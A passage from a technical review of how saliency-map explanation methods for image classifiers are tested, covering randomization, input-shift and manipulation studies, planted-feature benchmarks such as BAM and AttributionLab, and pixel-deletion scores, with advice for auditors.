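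*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps as well as the maps themselves. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the network's output to its input, so that each explanation method corresponds to a set of probabilities for the routes. The Hellinger distance between two such sets, p and q, is

H = √(1 − Σ √(p q))

where the sum runs over all routes. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no route in common. Say there are two routes, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before randomization and 0.1 and 0.9 after. The distance is 0.63. If both routes end at the same pixel, though, that pixel gets the same attribution either way, and the map doesn't change.

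The experiments showed something like this. The distance jumped when the first layer became random and soon levelled off near the value for fully random networks. But on ViT-B/16, a transformer, the map from the paper's own version of relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.454 with the original map after full randomization, the highest of any method tested. The paper accepts that the map fails. It finds that the information is lost between the calculation and the picture, much as the sign of each value is lost when a display shows only brightness. This finding may help researchers design better methods, but it doesn't help someone who has only the picture.

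The choice of measure can still decide the outcome. Suppose six pixels have attributions of 20, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the trained network, and 20, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 with the random one. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, because the first pixel dominates the sum. Their rank correlation is −0.14, because the order of the other five is reversed. By reporting only one of these numbers, a tester could claim either that the map barely changed or that it no longer resembled the original.

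A careful tester would make the following choices and report them.

- Use signed values for the main comparison, and repeat it on the picture exactly as users will see it. If the method multiplies by the image, make the maps without that factor too.
- Divide each map by the root mean square of its values. Dividing by the maximum lets one extreme pixel change the whole comparison.
- Explain the same category throughout, and include photographs with at least two objects from different categories.
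- State how the new weights were drawn, and repeat the test with several draws. The 2018 forerunner used a standard deviation of 0.01, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues scaled the random weights to the size of each layer and made ten draws per layer. They suspect that the choice affects how noisy the gradients become.
- Randomize from the top and from the bottom, and end with no trained weights at all. At each step, check how far the logits have moved, because a map should not change more than the network does.
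- Give signed rank correlation and at least one measure that takes account of position, with its constants.
- Run the same comparison on random noise, on an edge detector and on two maps from the unchanged network.
- Decide before the test what will count as a pass. The study of object detectors counts every method as passing in its text, because all the maps changed, but describes Faster R-CNN as failing in the captions to its pictures.

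## Shifted inputs and deliberately altered maps

A randomization test changes what a network computes and checks whether the map changes too. The reverse test leaves the computation alone, changes only the numbers that encode the image, and checks that the map stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues called this requirement input invariance. It comes up in practice because some programs store black as 0 and white as 1, others store black as −1 and white as 0, and a network can work equally well with either.

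### Two networks that compute the same thing

Take a trained network and add a constant m to every input. To cancel the shift, subtract its effect from the bias of each neuron in the first layer:

x₂ = x₁ + m

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Each neuron then computes w · x₂ + b₂ = w · x₁ + b₁. The later layers receive the same numbers, so the two networks give the same logits and gradients for corresponding images.

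For example, a neuron with a weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an input of 0.5 outputs 1. Shifting the input by −1 makes it −0.5, and raising the bias to 2 keeps the output at 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases. But gradient times input goes from 1 to −1, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The feature now seems to count against the category instead of for it. Moving the baseline to −1 restores the original attribution, since (−0.5 + 1) × 2 = 1.

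Kindermans and colleagues compared two such networks on MNIST. The first had three layers of 1,024 neurons and took digits encoded from 0 to 1 as input. The second was a copy with new biases that took digits encoded from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. They later replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern, which they added to every digit and cancelled in the biases.

| Method | Same map after a shift of −1? | Same map after adding a checkerboard? |
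|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Yes | Yes, by construction |
| Gradient times input | No | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes | Yes |

The black baseline passed the first test because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the other values. PatternAttribution takes its reference point from how pixel values vary together in the training data, and adding a constant doesn't change this relationship. SmoothGrad only averages several maps made by another method, so it passed or failed along with that method.

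Guided backpropagation passes, which shows how weak this test is. The two networks have the same weights and activations, so any method that uses nothing else will pass, even one that barely responds to the upper layers or always produces a blank map.

In the checkerboard experiment, the pattern appeared in the maps of the methods that failed. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift to put a hand-drawn cat into the map of one particular digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The maps from the same methods then showed a cat as the explanation for the network's answer.

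### Moving the baseline with the input

The integrated gradients maps are all arithmetically correct. The shifted neuron outputs 2 at zero and 1 at −0.5, so an attribution of −1 equals the change in its score. Zero stands for white in the second encoding, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other compares it with a white one. It is a mistake to read both maps as the same comparison.

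The natural reply to Kindermans and colleagues is therefore that the baseline should move with the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list this among their axioms as affine scale invariance. It is the requirement about Fahrenheit and Celsius that helped to single out the straight line, and it applies to a feature's zero point as well as its units. Lundstrom and colleagues give the correct formula, after noting that earlier papers had applied the conversion in the wrong direction:

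A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F ∘ T⁻¹)

Here A is the attribution method, x the input, x′ the baseline and F the network. T converts one feature from xᵢ to cxᵢ + d, and F ∘ T⁻¹ undoes the conversion before computing the score. In the example, T subtracts 1 from both the input and the baseline, and F ∘ T⁻¹ is the neuron with a bias of 2. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved this for a family of methods that includes Aumann-Shapley, the cost-sharing rule behind integrated gradients. The right baseline for the checkerboard network is therefore the checkerboard itself, which would restore the original map.

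By this standard, the problem lies with the plain gradient. If the input doubles from 0.5 to 1, the weight must halve from 2 to 1 to keep the output the same. The gradient then also falls from 2 to 1, while integrated gradients still gives 1. The change wouldn't be visible in a saliency map if every pixel were scaled by the same factor, but preprocessing often divides the red, green and blue values by different numbers, which changes the relative sizes of their gradients.

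Moving the baseline is not always possible. Gradient times input doesn't have one. An engineer who receives a finished network may not know that someone shifted its inputs, and so can't tell which image now represents black. Some conversions, such as from red, green and blue to brightness and colour differences, also mix features, so the new attributions don't match the old ones one to one.

Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data before making the maps. This helps if the normalization reverses the exact shift, but they acknowledge that it isn't a general solution. They point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice something equivalent in the explanation of a model's output for sound or text.

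### Small changes to the image

The experiments with shifts required a change to the network's biases, but Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered only the image. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly, and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. The label stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the maps could change drastically. In one example, the alteration moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

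Random changes to the input also altered the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, whether the maps came from plain gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so a viewer would see a smaller difference than that count suggests. Still, the brightest pixels can change even without an attacker, which is a good reason not to read anything into individual ones.

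Deliberate changes to an image disrupted the maps far more than random ones did, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Someone could redirect the doctor's attention without altering the diagnosis, so checking only the diagnosis would not reveal the tampering.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that their maps matched a picture of the researchers' choice. A photograph of a dog could have the map of a cat, or one that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". This worked for six methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which had passed the earlier test with the cat. For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet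 photographs for the VGG-16 network. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's whole list of outputs was on the order of 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites these two papers for the claim that altered images can also fool Grad-CAM, but neither paper tested Grad-CAM. The evidence against Grad-CAM comes from retrained networks.

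### Why the map can move while the score stays still

The images that get the same score from a network form a surface in the space of possible images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. A small step along a nearly flat part of the surface leaves both the score and the gradient's direction almost unchanged. Where the surface bends sharply, a step of the same size can turn the gradient much further. For example, a step of length 1 turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees on a circular contour with a radius of 100, but by about 57 degrees on one with a radius of 1.

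The number of pixels makes matters worse. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a simple model whose score is g(w · x), where g is a curved function. When the image changes by δ, the gradient changes relative to its original size by approximately

(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

In a linear model, g″ is zero, so the map can't change. In a curved model, many tiny pixel changes can add up. If n pixel values have equal weights whose squares sum to 1, changing each value by ε can move w · x by ε√n. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that is 388 times ε. In this model, the change that affects the map most also affects the prediction most. In deeper networks, these can be different changes, which is how a map can change while the label does not.

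Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the gradient can turn:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are two images with the same score, and d is the distance between them along the surface. λ is the surface's largest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers networks that use the softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

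softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The number β sets how sharply the softplus bends. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, its slope rises from 0.475 to 0.525 if β is 1, but from almost 0 to almost 1 if β is 100. The ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so its curvature there is unbounded. The theorem therefore explains why rounding the ReLU protects a map, but doesn't prove that every ReLU network is vulnerable. The evidence that ReLU networks are vulnerable comes from the experiments.

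Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the methods are not broken, because a gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The maps differ because that sensitivity changes so fast between the two images. This is a fair defence of how the maps are calculated, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants an explanation that holds for any scan that looks the same.

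### Smoother maps and smoother networks

As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the ReLU with a softplus when making the map, while the original network still makes the predictions. With β around 1, this recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all six methods. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed map directly, but this was much harder.

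The smoothed map explains a rounded version of the network, so it has the same trade-off with faithfulness as SmoothGrad. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that as β falls, gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which are insensitive to much of what the upper layers have learned. Some of the added stability may come from losing that information, so it would be sensible to repeat the weight randomization test on the smoothed maps.

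Researchers have also tried to train networks with less curvature. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) notes that using the softplus throughout a network makes values grow with depth. With β at 1, an input of 0 becomes log 2 after one softplus, log 3 after two and log(n + 1) after n. The paper corrects the function to prevent this growth and lets training adjust β, with a penalty for sharp bends.

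Training a classifier to produce more stable saliency maps can reduce its accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, from 96.3% to 70.8%, and smoothing the feature maps as well reduced it to 66.6%. On Fashion MNIST, a measure of how much gradient maps change relative to the logits, where lower is better, rose from 11.03 to 13.12 with adversarial training, and adding smoothing lowered it only to 11.77.

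Training with larger steps is another option, and it takes less computation. According to Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, steers training away from solutions where the error changes sharply with the weights. They prove that under idealized conditions the network also curves less with respect to its inputs. In experiments on ImageNette, a higher learning rate made gradient maps more robust with almost no extra computation. Penalizing curvature directly took about four times as long but gave the highest accuracy.

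The benefit often did not extend to attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of the image. These weights normally add up to 1. If all the weight can sit on one patch, an attacker may be able to move it all to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that larger learning rates can make such concentration more likely. Robustness improved again when they removed the requirement that the weights add up to 1, but they present this as a test of the cause, not a finished solution.

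*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) proposes SRD as a more robust method of explanation and repeats the targeted manipulation on 100 pairs of ImageNet images with VGG-16. SRD's maps stayed closest to the originals on both SSIM and Pearson correlation, which is useful evidence that they are stable but not that they are faithful to the model.

### Networks retrained to give misleading maps

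Altering an image can make the map misleading only for that image. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) instead altered the network, so that its maps were misleading even for images it had not been trained on. They trained three ImageNet networks further to produce maps of a chosen kind while still classifying correctly. In one version, they aimed to make Grad-CAM highlight the border of the image wherever the object was. They counted successes among 10,000 validation images, using a threshold they had set themselves.

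| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 71.5% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Maps that highlighted the frame | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |

A buyer who saw only the second row would have no reason to suspect anything. Making the maps wrong in a specific way was harder. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in 200 composite pictures that contained both. They succeeded about 95% of the time with layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG19, but almost always failed on DenseNet121.

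Heo and colleagues tested whether the new map was wrong or the retrained network had really started to use the frame. They used a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to hide the most important pixels from Grad-CAM. When they altered image regions in the order given by the original map, the scores of the original and retrained networks fell in almost the same way. Altering regions in the order given by the new map lowered scores less than altering them in a random order. The retrained network was therefore still relying on much the same parts of the image, and the new map was wrong.

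Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test but could still be manipulated, because someone who controls the weights can control a map that depends on them. Adversarial training didn't prevent the manipulation, and adding random noise to the weights didn't expose it. SmoothGrad was more resistant. Heo and colleagues could get a convincing false map from it only by lowering the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right label among its five best guesses) by around 10 percentage points, a loss that a buyer could notice.

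### When the supplier also provides the explanation

Heo and colleagues describe a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer retrains the model so that the explanation gives both features no importance, without fixing the bias, and submits it to a regulator. Heo and colleagues built such a model, with essentially the same accuracy as the original. They think the regulator couldn't detect the bias without the original model or the training data.

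A regulator who can run the model can change the entry for sex in a record and run the model again. This would reveal any direct effect of sex on the prediction, whatever the explanation shows, but not bias that works through related features such as occupation. The regulator should use real records, because *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a model that discriminates on ordinary data while its LIME and SHAP explanations make it look unbiased.

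An auditor should therefore ask to run the model and see the preprocessing code, rather than accept finished maps. With the code, the auditor can convert the baseline back into an ordinary image and look at it. If the supplier calls it black and it turns out to be white or a checkerboard, the maps don't mean what the supplier says they mean. Mapping a blank image is also useful, because any pattern in the map comes from the model or the preprocessing.

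The auditor should also choose the test images, in case the supplier has altered its own. Remaking each map after adding slight noise to the image, and again with smoothing, will show whether the highlighted region depends on tiny details of the image. These checks are little use against a retrained network, whose maps can be stable and wrong. Comparing each map with one from a second method may help, but not reliably. When Heo and colleagues retrained ResNet50 to mislead relevance propagation about the location of the object, they also misled Grad-CAM on 42.1% of images. When they targeted Grad-CAM, they misled relevance propagation on only 0.8%, so comparing the two maps would usually have exposed the problem.

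The most direct check on a retrained network is to cover the highlighted region, cover randomly chosen regions of the same size, and compare how far the score falls. If covering the highlighted region lowers the score no more than covering the random ones across many images, the auditor should reject the maps, however accurate the model is.

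## Testing maps where the important features are known

Auditors can cover part of an image to test a network that someone else trained. Researchers who train the network themselves can choose the training data so that they know in advance part of what a correct map should show.

In these tests, researchers usually know which of two features should matter more to the network. Suppose they paste the same grey square onto every training image in every category. The square gives no clue to the category, so the network should rely on it less than on the part of the photograph it covers. The network might still react to the square, so researchers can't be sure its importance is exactly zero, but they only need to control the data to predict which of the two matters more.

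Measuring relative importance also makes the test fairer. Two methods may use different scales, so a value of 0.1 from one can indicate the same importance as 0.6 from the other. And if the test only required low values on the square, a useless method that gave every pixel a zero would get a perfect score. Comparing each method's maps with its own maps for another network or image avoids both problems.

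### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim used this idea in BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods). They cut out objects of ten kinds, including backpacks, birds and dogs, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, including bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. They placed each object at a random position and sized it to cover between a third and a half of the scene image. They made 1,000 images for every pairing of object and scene, or 100,000 in total, and left out scenes that already contained one of the ten objects.

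Every object appears equally often in every scene, so knowing the object does not help identify the scene. Yang and Kim trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same images, one to classify the object and the other to classify the scene. They then removed either the object or the scene to check what each network relied on.

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
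| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene with no object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten categories, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The scene network did slightly better without the object and was usually more confident. The object was therefore less useful to this network than the patch of scene it covered.

Yang and Kim also trained ten networks to classify scenes, varying how many kinds of scene contained dogs. In the first training set, every bamboo forest had a dog and no other scene did, so a dog was a strong clue. In the last, every scene had a dog. Removing the dogs from test images of bamboo forests cut the first network's accuracy on them from 97% to 78%, but the last network's only from 95% to 93%. The results look more like a single step than a gradual change, although Yang and Kim treat the ten networks as a graded scale.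 Accuracy dropped by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six kinds of scene in the training images, and by no more than 2 points when they appeared in seven or more.

### Three scores

Yang and Kim keep only a map's positive attributions and scale them from 0 to 1. All three BAM scores then use the map's average value over the object's region.

The model contrast score compares two networks on the same images:

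model contrast = average in the object network − average in the scene network

If the dog's region averages 0.6 in the object network's maps and 0.2 in the scene network's, the score is 0.4. A method that traced the dog's outline equally strongly for both networks would score 0.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of images in which the region has a lower average value with the pasted object than without it. For example, an image counts as correct if the region averages 0.3 with the dog and 0.4 with the original bamboo. If 70 out of 100 images are correct, the rate is 70%, and the other 30 are false positives. Randomly chosen regions give about 50%.

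The input independence rate works with any network. A computer slightly adjusts the pixels of a dog until adding the dog to an image leaves all the network's logits almost unchanged. The score is the percentage of images in which adding the dog changes the saliency map's average over that region by less than 10%, a threshold that Yang and Kim chose by eye. For example, an image passes if the average rises from 0.40 to 0.43, a change of 7.5%, but fails if it rises to 0.60.

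A method needs to do well on more than one score. A uniformly grey map never changes, so it would have a perfect input independence rate, but its model contrast and input dependence would both be zero.

Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. The plain gradient did about as well on the two that compare images, but its model contrast was low. SmoothGrad improved the gradient's contrast, but TCAV had the highest. TCAV scores a whole concept such as "dog" for a category instead of scoring pixels, so the other two tests don't apply to it. Guided backpropagation's maps showed the dog's edges for all ten scene networks.

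The methods did worst on input independence. Apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods gave the region much more weight in over 80% of images once the dog was added, although the dog had almost no effect on the output. These methods included integrated gradients and gradient times input, which makes sense because both multiply by the pixel values.

The 80% figure measures how often a picture would mislead a viewer, which may be more often than the underlying numbers are wrong. A dog can have no effect as a whole even if its parts do. If the head adds 3 to a logit and the body subtracts 3, a map that marks both is correct, but dropping the negative values still makes the region brighter.

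Because the rankings differ, the choice of method depends on the task. Seeing how retraining changed a model requires high contrast between networks, but avoiding false positives is more important for judging whether an object highlighted in a single network's map matters.

### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a scene network could ignore the dogs completely, even when they are a reliable clue, because the scene alone is enough. Yang and Kim's removal check partly answers this, since the 19-point drop in bamboo forests shows that the first network did use the dogs in some images. But it still recognized 78% of the forests without them, so nobody knows how much the dog contributed to the classification of any particular image.

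Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by making the other clues useless. Their procedure for a pair of bird species is as follows.

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other species. If r is 0.5, the bird no longer gives any information about the label.
2. Alter the photographs that now carry one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new photographs prepared in the same way.

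A network that ignores the alteration can't have an expected accuracy above r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r at 0.5, a network that gets 95% right must be using the watermark. The test then measures how much of the map falls there:

share = (sum of |sᵢ| inside the region) / (sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image)

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. The share should be close to 100% however small the region is. In photographs without a watermark, the region is the place where the watermark would have been, since the network can use its absence as a clue.

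Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of tern. They altered the images by blurring, changing the brightness, shifting the hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. None of the five explanation methods, which included the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

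The methods often found a watermark more easily than the empty place where one was missing, so a map could mislead people about why the network chose the category without watermarks. SHAP did better with larger watermarks, but no method was reliable on inconspicuous alterations, which are the ones an engineer is most likely to miss.

It may be too strict to expect 100%. High accuracy shows that the network's choice of category depends on the alteration, but the logits can still vary a little with other pixels, and a gradient map would correctly show this. But that doesn't explain why the share clearly rose during training only in SHAP's maps of watermarks. It should have risen in the other maps too, because a network had to rely more on the alteration as it became more accurate.

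Zhou and colleagues also tried values of r above 0.5, which made the bird useful again. They used the Shapley value to calculate the smallest share of the credit that the alteration should get. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is always right. Its accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the alteration, with or without the bird. Adding the alteration first gains 50 points, and adding it second gains at least 20. The average is at least 35 points out of a total gain of 50, so the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

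The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues changed the articles in beer reviews so that only "a" or "the" predicted the label. The networks were over 97% accurate, but in the first one tested, articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Setting the weights by hand

Even if every useful feature in the data is known, a network may learn to use only some of them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a training set of two images, one per category. Each had a shape in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The trained network was always right when given only the small shapes, but did no better than chance when given only the central ones. A map that did not highlight the centre would therefore have been correct, but a benchmark that treated both shapes as ground truth would have marked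 it wrong.

They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their main network names the most common of several colours in an image by counting pixels. The first step is to recognize a whole number N, such as a particular level of red:

I(x > i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I(x = N) = ReLU(I(x > N − 1) − I(x > N))

For N = 5, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. The network recognizes a colour when its red, green and blue values all match:

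C = ReLU(I(red matches) + I(green matches) + I(blue matches) − 2)

Later layers add up C over the image, so each colour's logit is the number of pixels of that colour. All the coloured pixels matter equally, and the background doesn't matter. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network.

Zhang and colleagues score a map by its precision (how much of its attribution is on relevant pixels) and its recall (how much of the relevant area it covers). They combine the two:

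F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A map with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 has an F₁ of 0.53, just above the pass mark of 0.5.

Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the image's actual background, a dark grey (20 out of 255 in red, green and blue) that a viewer would hardly distinguish from black. LIME treats patches of the image as single features, and it passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into them. DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP, found the right pixels but often got their signs wrong. Grad-CAM passed on the pixels that counted in favour of a category, after the researchers blurred the ground truth to match its coarse maps.

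Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the deletion score, which measures how the output changes when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. They ranked the explanation methods by this score and by the ground truth, and the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.61. When they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.47. For a similar score that adds pixels instead of deleting them, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, so that score then gave almost no information about which methods were faithful.

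*XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs datasets with models whose correct attributions can be worked out. It defines these attributions relative to a baseline, so a tester knows which comparison a method should make.

### Why a box around the object is not ground truth

It is much easier to ask people to outline the object and then check whether the map falls inside. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen methods and includes three scores of this type. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel is inside the outline. Another score measures how many of a fixed number of top pixels are inside. Relevance rank accuracy instead uses as many top pixels as the outline contains, so if the outline contains 100 pixels and 40 of the map's top 100 fall inside it, the score is 0.40.

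If someone scores maps of BAM images by how well they match a box drawn around the pasted dog, a map that highlights the dog gets a high score for both networks, even though it is wrong for the scene network.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used outlines to check whether larger networks have better explanations. They tested five methods on 11 networks and three image collections. In 90 comparisons of smaller and larger networks of the same type, the largest scored significantly higher in only 11 (12%). Most of the differences were small.

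The results were worst for X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The networks diagnosed it reasonably well. The best had an AUC of 0.87, which means it gave a diseased X-ray a higher score than a healthy one 87% of the time. But the maps' relevance rank accuracy ranged from only 0.009 to 0.033. The doctors' outlines covered an average of 1.4% of the image, so a random map would score about 0.014.

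Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the outlines. But the maps could also be wrong, or nearly right but miss a very small target. The scores can't distinguish these cases, and Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that an outline may leave out information useful for the diagnosis. If a larger network makes more use of an object's surroundings, a faithful map will overlap less with the outline. Their study is good evidence that larger networks don't produce maps closer to the outlines people draw, but it doesn't show whether those maps are less faithful.

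An outline can serve as ground truth once a separate check has shown that the network relies on what is inside the outline. The object network in BAM passed such a check when its accuracy fell to 9.7% without the objects.

### Which methods lead now

No method leads on all the recent benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compared six methods on silhouettes of computer-drawn birds. The birds come from an earlier benchmark called FunnyBirds and have six parts, such as a beak and wings. Removing a part and running the network again gives its importance:

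importance of part = score with the part − score without it

If the score is 0.9 for the whole bird and 0.3 without the wings, the wings have an importance of 0.6. The training images included birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings was not a new kind of input for the network.

The researchers used three measures to compare the maps with these importances. Overlap adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. Separation measures how well the map distinguishes relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores 0.5. Divergence measures how far the distribution of attributions is from the true one.

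| Method | Overlap (higher is better) | Separation (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME came last on overlap and first on the other two measures. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients led on overlap, but their lead means little because their scores varied so much between images (standard deviations of about 0.43). LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into patches, which made it easy to separate a silhouette from an empty background, but according to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues both methods were still poor at assigning importance to the right parts of the bird. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM, which did so well in BAM.

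Which method scores best can also depend on how a test defines importance. The same paper's test on tables of numbers defined a feature's true importance as the effect of lowering it by one-hundredth of its range. The gradient measures almost exactly that, and its overlap score was 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients. This doesn't make the gradient better for measuring a feature's total contribution.

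### Are planted features too easy?

A pasted dog or a watermark is simpler than most of what a network learns from natural photographs, so a method might do well on the planted feature and badly on a real one. Yang and Kim accept that good results on BAM don't guarantee good results on real images, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason to be particularly wary of good results. They used three sets of photographs to train networks to tell cats from dogs. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no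 longer predicted the animal.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. The watermarked area got about twice the average importance whichever set a network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread during training explained only 2% to 3%. Testing only networks trained with the informative watermark would have made the methods look good at finding a watermark the network relied on.

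Some of the importance given to uninformative watermarks may have been deserved, because a network can use a watermark to correct for the brightening it causes in the picture underneath. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect them. But Clark and colleagues found another sign that the methods were responding to the picture. When they reversed the encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. They did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods with the fewest false positives in BAM.

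BAM's model contrast score partly avoids this problem because it compares two networks on the same picture. A conspicuous object is equally conspicuous in both cases, so a method that responds only to the object's appearance gets no credit. Such a method can still score well on the share of attribution inside a planted region.

Failures are more informative, but an example that looks easy to a person may be hard for a method. The colour detector in AttributionLab responds to only one exact value, so its output probably changes much more abruptly than that of most trained networks. If a method fails on it, the method doesn't work for every network of that type, which is all that Zhang and colleagues use it to show. The method might still work on the network that an engineer needs to explain.

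The best way to find out is to do a dry run, as Zhou and colleagues advise. Before explaining the real model, the engineer trains one that must use a known feature and checks whether the chosen method finds it. The feature should resemble the suspected fault, so a hospital worried about faint scanner marks should plant faint marks rather than a large logo. It would also be sensible to train a second network on data where the marks are equally common in every category. If both networks' maps highlight the marks equally, the method is no use for detecting whether a model relies on them.

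## Deleting the pixels a map marks and retraining

Deletion tests measure how far the network's score falls when the researcher removes the pixels a map ranks highest. They work on ordinary photographs, whereas tests with planted features require the researcher to alter the training data.

### Deleting pixels without retraining

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels. They replaced the squares with random values one at a time, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. A map's result is the average drop in the score:

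average drop = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), for k = 0 to L

where f is the score, x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after k replacements. If the score goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.3, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is 0.33. Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of them had helped to invent, did best. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The network had learned from a different collection, and the researchers suspected that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

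Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularized a version with two scores in *RISE* (2018). The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the confidence curve as pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the image, highest-ranked first, so higher is better. They used a blurred copy because the classifier could label an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas a balloon.

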